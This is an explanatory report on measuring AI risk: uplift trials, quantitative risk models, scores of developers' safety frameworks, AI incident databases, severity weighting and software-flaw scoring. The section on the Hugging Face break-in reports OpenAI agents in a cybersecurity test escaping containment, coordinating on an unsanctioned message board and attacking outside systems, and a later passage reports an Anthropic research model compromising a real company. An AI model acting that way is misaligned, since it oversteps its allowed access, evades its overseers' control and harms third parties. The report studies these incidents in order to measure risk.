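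An uplift trial measures u directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without access to AI models, give both groups the same tasks, and compare their success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including one where its success rate was 69%, compared with 55% for the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

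In the invented example, an uplift of 1.4 would add 4 deaths a year instead of 20. The top of the range would add 16, and at the bottom, the model would slightly reduce deaths by misleading attackers.

Only about nine people completed all the core tasks, so the result for that outcome is even less certain. A standard calculation from the percentages gives a 95% range for the uplift of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. A trial would need about 630 participants, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

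The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about experts, or about the stronger models that developers have released since. Volunteers may also try less hard than a determined attacker, who could spend years on a project and hire help. No trial of this kind can show how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

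In cybersecurity, the highest thresholds partly concern what a model can do alone, which a comparison between groups of people would not measure. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity refers to automation, so a model could considerably increase the harm from hacking without reaching that level. A randomised trial with skilled hackers could detect that increase.

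### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model estimates every factor in the chain and multiplies them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by the research organisation SaferAI, contains nine such models, each for a different kind of cyber attack. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the attack into stages.
2. Show experts how an AI model scored on two cybersecurity benchmarks.
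3. Ask them how a model with those scores would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage, and how unsure they are.
4. Draw a value for each factor at random from the experts' ranges, multiply, and repeat many times to get a range of results.

SaferAI found that AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets, though which of these mattered most varied by type of attack. Some of the "experts" were AI models, whose estimates, unlike a trial result, are not independent evidence. The design still avoids the weakness that Dawes found in how people combine evidence, because a computer combines it.

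Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that each of the five terms in the invented example, N, p, u − 1, s and H, is within a factor of three of the value used above. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in each direction. The estimate of 20 deaths a year becomes a range of 1.7 to 233 deaths a year.

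A perfect uplift trial would remove the uncertainty about only one of the five terms, which would narrow the range to between 2.2 and 180. For a much better estimate, researchers would also need to learn more about attackers, safeguards and damage.

The average of the possible results is about 61 deaths a year, three times the original estimate, because high values raise the average more than low values lower it. An analyst who multiplies five best guesses therefore understates the expected harm. The gap would be larger if the harm from a successful attack were heavy-tailed.

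Stelling and colleagues found that none of the developers' frameworks they examined gave probability or severity scores for its risk models. Meta had published scenarios for each outcome it wanted to prevent, and xAI had published the main steps in its biological and chemical scenarios. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but had not connected it to particular scenarios.

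### Twelve frameworks, no numerical tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria concern how a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A company could state its tolerance in words, partly in numbers (as the probability of a described scenario), or fully in numbers (as severity multiplied by probability). For example, a numerical tolerance could be less than a 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year.

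All twelve companies scored 0% for a tolerance fully in numbers. The table gives their other scores.

| Company | Overall score | Tolerance in words | Tolerance partly in numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% |
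| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Some of the small differences are debatable. In the last column, OpenAI received 10% for roughly quantifying severe harm, while xAI received nothing, although its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion are more exact. This is possibly because xAI's figures covered only misuse, while the criterion covers all risks. Meta received its 10% merely for hoping to encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But the row of zeros does not depend on fine judgements, because no company had stated an acceptable probability for a given amount of harm.

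The overall scores are a composite index in which a numerical tolerance has little weight. Under the published weights, a company that went from 0% to 100% on that criterion would gain only 2.3 percentage points overall, though that would be enough to move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The scores also measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do.

Some of the frameworks have changed since the assessment, which used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 still defines catastrophic risk in words, though Anthropic says its new risk reports quantify risk. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Its rule for accepting risk refers to "acceptable levels" without giving a number, so an outsider can't tell how much risk OpenAI would accept.

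### Thresholds or numbers?

Supporters of thresholds described in words argue that nobody knows enough to define them more precisely. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, which leaves room to learn, though it concedes that developers may disagree about what a good argument is. A range from 1.7 to 233 deaths gives this position some support, since a company that published only "20 deaths a year" would overstate the precision of its estimate.

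The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests another reason why exact estimates may not be needed. A developer that runs a model on its own computers will probably discover small cases of misuse before large ones, and can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for ordinary cybercrime but less reassuring if the first successful attack causes a pandemic, and it does not apply to open-weight models.

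Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. Outsiders will find it hard to criticise an unstated tolerance or notice if the company relaxes it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the 2026 update, welcomes the new lower thresholds but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

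This matters more now that governments use the frameworks. They have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is unclear. A regulator would find it hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable" or to act "as appropriate".

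Thresholds written in words also make it easier to change the baseline. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. Suppose five developers release equally capable models that together add 20 deaths a year. Each could truthfully argue that withdrawing its model would save almost nobody, since attackers would use one of the other four. A limit on the combined deaths would expose the problem, although no developer could meet it alone.

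A numerical tolerance would also be hard to enforce. If plausible estimates run from 1.7 to 233 deaths a year and the limit is 50, a developer could choose assumptions that keep its estimate below the limit. Regulators would do better to start with factors that can be tested. A developer could promise that fewer than 1% of expert attempts to get past its safeguards will succeed, and an outside tester could check. No framework scored above 10% for measurable limits of this kind on safeguards against misuse. Yet cutting the real success rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the added harm tenfold, even if every other number in the formula were wrong.

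## Do AI incident and software vulnerability counts agree with severity-weighted ones?

Incident databases record harm that AI has done or nearly done, unlike risk models, which estimate the harm it could do. Two of the largest databases are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Their totals depend on how people report and group events as well as on how many events happen.

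### From news story to incident

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two collections work. Contributors send news articles, legal filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors group documents about the same event under one number. Just 123 named people had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated stories. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents. When the study was written, the database had 1,460 incidents, and the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

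A single entry in an incident count can cover a great deal of harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, explains that incident 3 combines 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. The two crashes killed 346 people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some kinds of event are inherently ambiguous to index and that editors cannot avoid uncertainty about an incident's severity.

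*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the two collections with a third and applied one grouping rule to all of them, counting each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits, as one incident. It found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. This count is more consistent, but it still includes only reported incidents.

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

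recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents recorded

If use of a technology triples while the number of incidents per use halves and the share of incidents recorded doubles, the database will show three times as many incidents even though the technology has become safer to use.

Media attention affects what share of AI incidents databases record. A shocking chatbot reply in English to an American user is much more likely to reach a database than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Someone has to notice the harm, realise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell a reporter, and then the database's editors have to find the story and accept it.

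Reporting rules do little to fill the gaps. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but the authorities don't have to publish them. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the companies had reported fewer than 2%.

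Mengesha and colleagues show how much measures of one kind of harm can differ. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
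| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual harms in those entries, without duplicates | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The enormous rise in the second row comes almost entirely from two records that describe general patterns, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the last three rows, chatbots appear to have become safer per conversation while total harmful responses grew. These estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation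 fell.

Even the last row is a rate of bad responses rather than injuries, so a clumsy reply that the user ignores counts the same as one that contributes to a death.

### How many incidents was the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database logged the break-in as incident 1604, with 12 reports attached.

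The OECD monitor has at least six entries about the Hugging Face break-in, dated from 21 July to 6 September. Some cover only the break-in, such as OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Others include related events. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) adds a customer's account at a second company, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds a programming website. The four-day window may explain some of the repetition, but two of the entries are only a day apart.

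Counting agents would give a much larger number. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier accounts had assumed one or two attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agent actions are another possible unit, and Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of them, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

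| Unit | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 1 |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | At least 6 |
| Attacking agents | About 700 |
| Recovered agent actions | About 17,600 |

The number of agents that attacked helps estimate how readily agents misbehave, but only when divided by a suitable total. The 700 attackers were about 58% of the agents on the message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test. If there were 20,000, 3.5% of them attacked. The 700 also coordinated with one another, so counting them as 700 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

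None of the four units measures the damage. Dubach reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had reached users. An attack by a single agent with the same results would have harmed Hugging Face about as much, though it would perhaps have been less alarming as a sign of what groups of agents might do.

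A single record can also hide how many attempts failed. In incident 1629 of the AI Incident Database, an Anthropic research model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised one real company's application. This case would look far larger than the Hugging Face break-in by number of targets, but not by number of companies compromised.

These entries are unusual. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026. The Hugging Face break-in was one of these, less than 1% of the total.

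### Self-driving vehicles, weighted by severity

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a count of incidents with a severity-weighted total. It used 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and gave each severity level a weight.

| Severity | Weight | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of weighted total |
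| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted the incidents in each of the 128 months and summed their weights, then fitted a straight line to each series.

| Monthly series | Average | Change per month | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of incidents | 0.59 | +0.006 | 0.775 |
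| Severity-weighted total | 1.41 | +0.011 | 0.078 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that incident frequency had stabilised but that incidents might be starting to have a higher impact. Monthly frequency and impact had a correlation of 0.47, so the months with many incidents were often not the months with the most severe ones.

A p-value of 0.078 is weak evidence that the weighted total rose. The study did not test the difference between the two slopes, so this p-value is not evidence that the weighted total rose faster than the count.

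The published slopes instead imply a slight fall in average severity. The number of incidents rose each month by about 1.0% of its average, while the severity-weighted total rose by about 0.8% of its average.

The claim that frequency had stabilised is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the study, a regression designed for counts found that incidents rose by 44% about every 37 months, with a p-value of 0.007. Abraham and colleagues say the two results are not directly comparable because the regression used a standardised time scale, but rescaling time does not change a p-value. The monthly count had a variance of 0.75, so the standard error of the 0.006 slope would be about 0.002. That would make the rise statistically significant, so the figure of 0.775 is probably a mistake.

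A more basic problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the severity scale rates an incident's impact on national security, so it is a poor guide to injuries. None of the fatal crashes, including the Tesla crash of May 2016 and the Uber crash of March 2018, counts as severe. The three "substantial" incidents are a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise vehicle that dragged a pedestrian.

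Recoding only the Tesla and Uber deaths from minor to severe would reverse the trend. Both happened in the first half of the period, so giving each a weight of 50 would change the slope of the weighted series from +0.011 to about −0.005. Recoding later fatal crashes as well could make the slope positive again. There are so few serious cases that the direction of the trend depends on how a couple of them are coded.

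The database's count can be checked against collision reports in California, where companies that test self-driving vehicles must report every collision. The number of reports had a correlation of only 0.12 with the database's monthly incident count. After Cruise suspended its vehicles in October 2023, its reported collisions fell almost to zero, but incidents in the database rose because of the publicity.

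Companies must also report their mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell over that period, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The rate is too high by an unknown amount because some of the incidents happened outside California. The study therefore gives little evidence that the vehicles became more dangerous, and only slightly more that they became safer.

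### Ranking severity by who is affected

Some researchers avoid numerical weights because they doubt that anyone can choose them well. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, rank severity without saying how much worse one level is than the next. They used 816 expert annotations of incidents, each giving a type of harm and a group it affected, and put nine groups in order:

1. artists and content creators
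2. subjects
3. business
4. investors
5. workers
6. users
7. vulnerable groups
8. government and the public sector
9. the general public

Each type of harm then gets a score based on the ranks of the groups it affected. The published definition uses the area under a curve, but it simplifies to

score = (average rank − 0.5) / 9.

Harms to human rights and civil liberties had the highest counts, with 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but their score of 0.67 ranked joint sixth of nine types. Political and economic harms scored highest at 0.85, ahead of physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Financial and business harms scored lowest at 0.51.

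The ranking reflects who was harmed but not how severely, so a minor nuisance to the general public scores higher than the death of an artist. The score is also an average, so a type of harm with a single incident would score 0.94, close to the maximum, if that incident affected the general public. To compare totals, an analyst would also need the incident counts.

Averaging the ranks assumes equal steps between levels, which the method is meant to avoid doing. One incident at rank 1 and another at rank 9 give the same score as two at rank 5.

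When Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups up to five times in their ranking of whose harm matters most, the order of the harms hardly changed. But across all possible orders of the nine groups, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the results are not robust to large disagreements about that ranking.

### Incidents per unit of use

An insurer needs to know whether claims are growing faster than the business it covers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, built two indices for frontier AI, setting each to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

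- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's notices from users, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI

The usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level.

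Trout and colleagues warn that the incident index mixes harms that happened, misuse that companies prevented, and lawsuits over alleged harms. A company that bans more accounts raises the index even if its vigilance reduces harm. When they tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the incident database and the lawsuits, and gaps in the 2023 data made its incident index jump to 146.

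The size of the fall depends heavily on how well the two indices match. Business spending counts double in the usage index and grew 25-fold, although most incidents involved consumers. Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation figures with messages to its chatbot and found that incidents per message fell by only about 12% from 2024 to 2025.

The index gives every item within a series the same weight, so it cannot show whether harm per unit of use has fallen. If incidents per unit of use fell to 20% of their earlier level, a fivefold rise in average severity would leave harm per unit of use unchanged. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents have become more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, but that could happen without a fivefold rise in average severity.

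### Software flaws and their scores

Software security has had both a standard count and a standard severity score for about 20 years. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list has assigned identifiers to publicly known software flaws since 1999. Each entry adds one to the count, whether the flaw is in a widely used web server or a program that hardly anyone installs.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw that affects only the component containing it is:

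- exploitability = 8.22 × access route × complexity × privileges needed × user action needed
- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))
- score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

C, I and A stand for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

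A flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over the internet, without a password or any action by a user, has an exploitability of 3.9. If the attacker can read everything, change everything and shut the program down, the impact is 5.9 and the score is 9.8. If the attacker can only shut it down, or can only read secret data, the impact is 3.6 and the score is 7.5.

Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, exposed passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's secure websites. It scores 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A flaw that lets someone crash a program with a dozen users gets the same score, because the formula does not include how many people use the software. Under version 2 of CVSS, Heartbleed scored 5.0.

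In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the formula's designers had not justified its numbers, and that it does arithmetic on answers that can only be ranked, a fault it shares with many risk matrices. They also argued that organisations use CVSS as a measure of risk although it measures only technical severity. Version 4, published in 2023, replaced the formula with scores based on experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

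A total of CVSS scores would also resemble a count. If every flaw scored between 4 and 10, the average could change by at most a factor of 2.5. But the damage from two flaws can differ by a factor of thousands, since attackers use some against organisations around the world and never use most of the others.

In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found evidence that attackers had exploited 5.5% of about 76,000 software vulnerabilities published from 2009 to 2018. The true share is probably higher, because some attacks leave no trace that researchers can find.

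The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Unlike CVSS scores, these probabilities can be meaningfully added, and their sum is the expected number of flaws that attackers will exploit in that period. If a company has 1,000 flaws at 0.1% each and ten at 40% each, the expected number is 1 + 4, or 5. The ten flaws are about 1% of the count but 80% of the expected number exploited.

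EPSS does not measure the damage that exploitation would do. Multiplying an EPSS score by a CVSS score does not give expected harm, because CVSS scores are not proportional to damage. To calculate expected harm, a company would need its own estimate of what it could lose.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has kept a list of known exploited vulnerabilities since 2021. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation and clear advice on what to do about it. The list is a thresholded count. It excludes the many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, but a flaw used against one organisation counts the same as one used against thousands.

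### Flaws that AI finds

AI can increase the number of known flaws without making software worse, because the flaws already existed. Meta told investors in a 2026 securities filing, reproduced by Allmendinger and colleagues, that AI had enabled the discovery of vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale" and that discoveries might outpace repairs. If defenders find and repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, the CVE count rises even though the danger falls.

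Reports about the strongest models also concern severity. Trout and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. This description is more informative about danger than a count of flaws would be, because it covers how widely people use the software and whether the model can turn a discovery into an attack. It omits how much damage the attacks would do and how quickly the software's makers could repair the flaws.

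Suppose a model finds 1,000 software flaws, 50 of which attackers could profitably use. If the software's makers repair 900 at random, 100 flaws remain, including about five that attackers could profitably use. If they repair only the 50 dangerous ones, 950 flaws remain, but none that attackers could profitably use. The second outcome is safer, yet a count of unrepaired flaws would rank it as more dangerous.

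Some attacks succeed without using a flaw on the CVE list. In incident 1629, the Anthropic model gained access partly through credentials on an exposed debug page. Such a setup mistake on one company's website would not normally receive a CVE number, a CVSS score or an EPSS probability.
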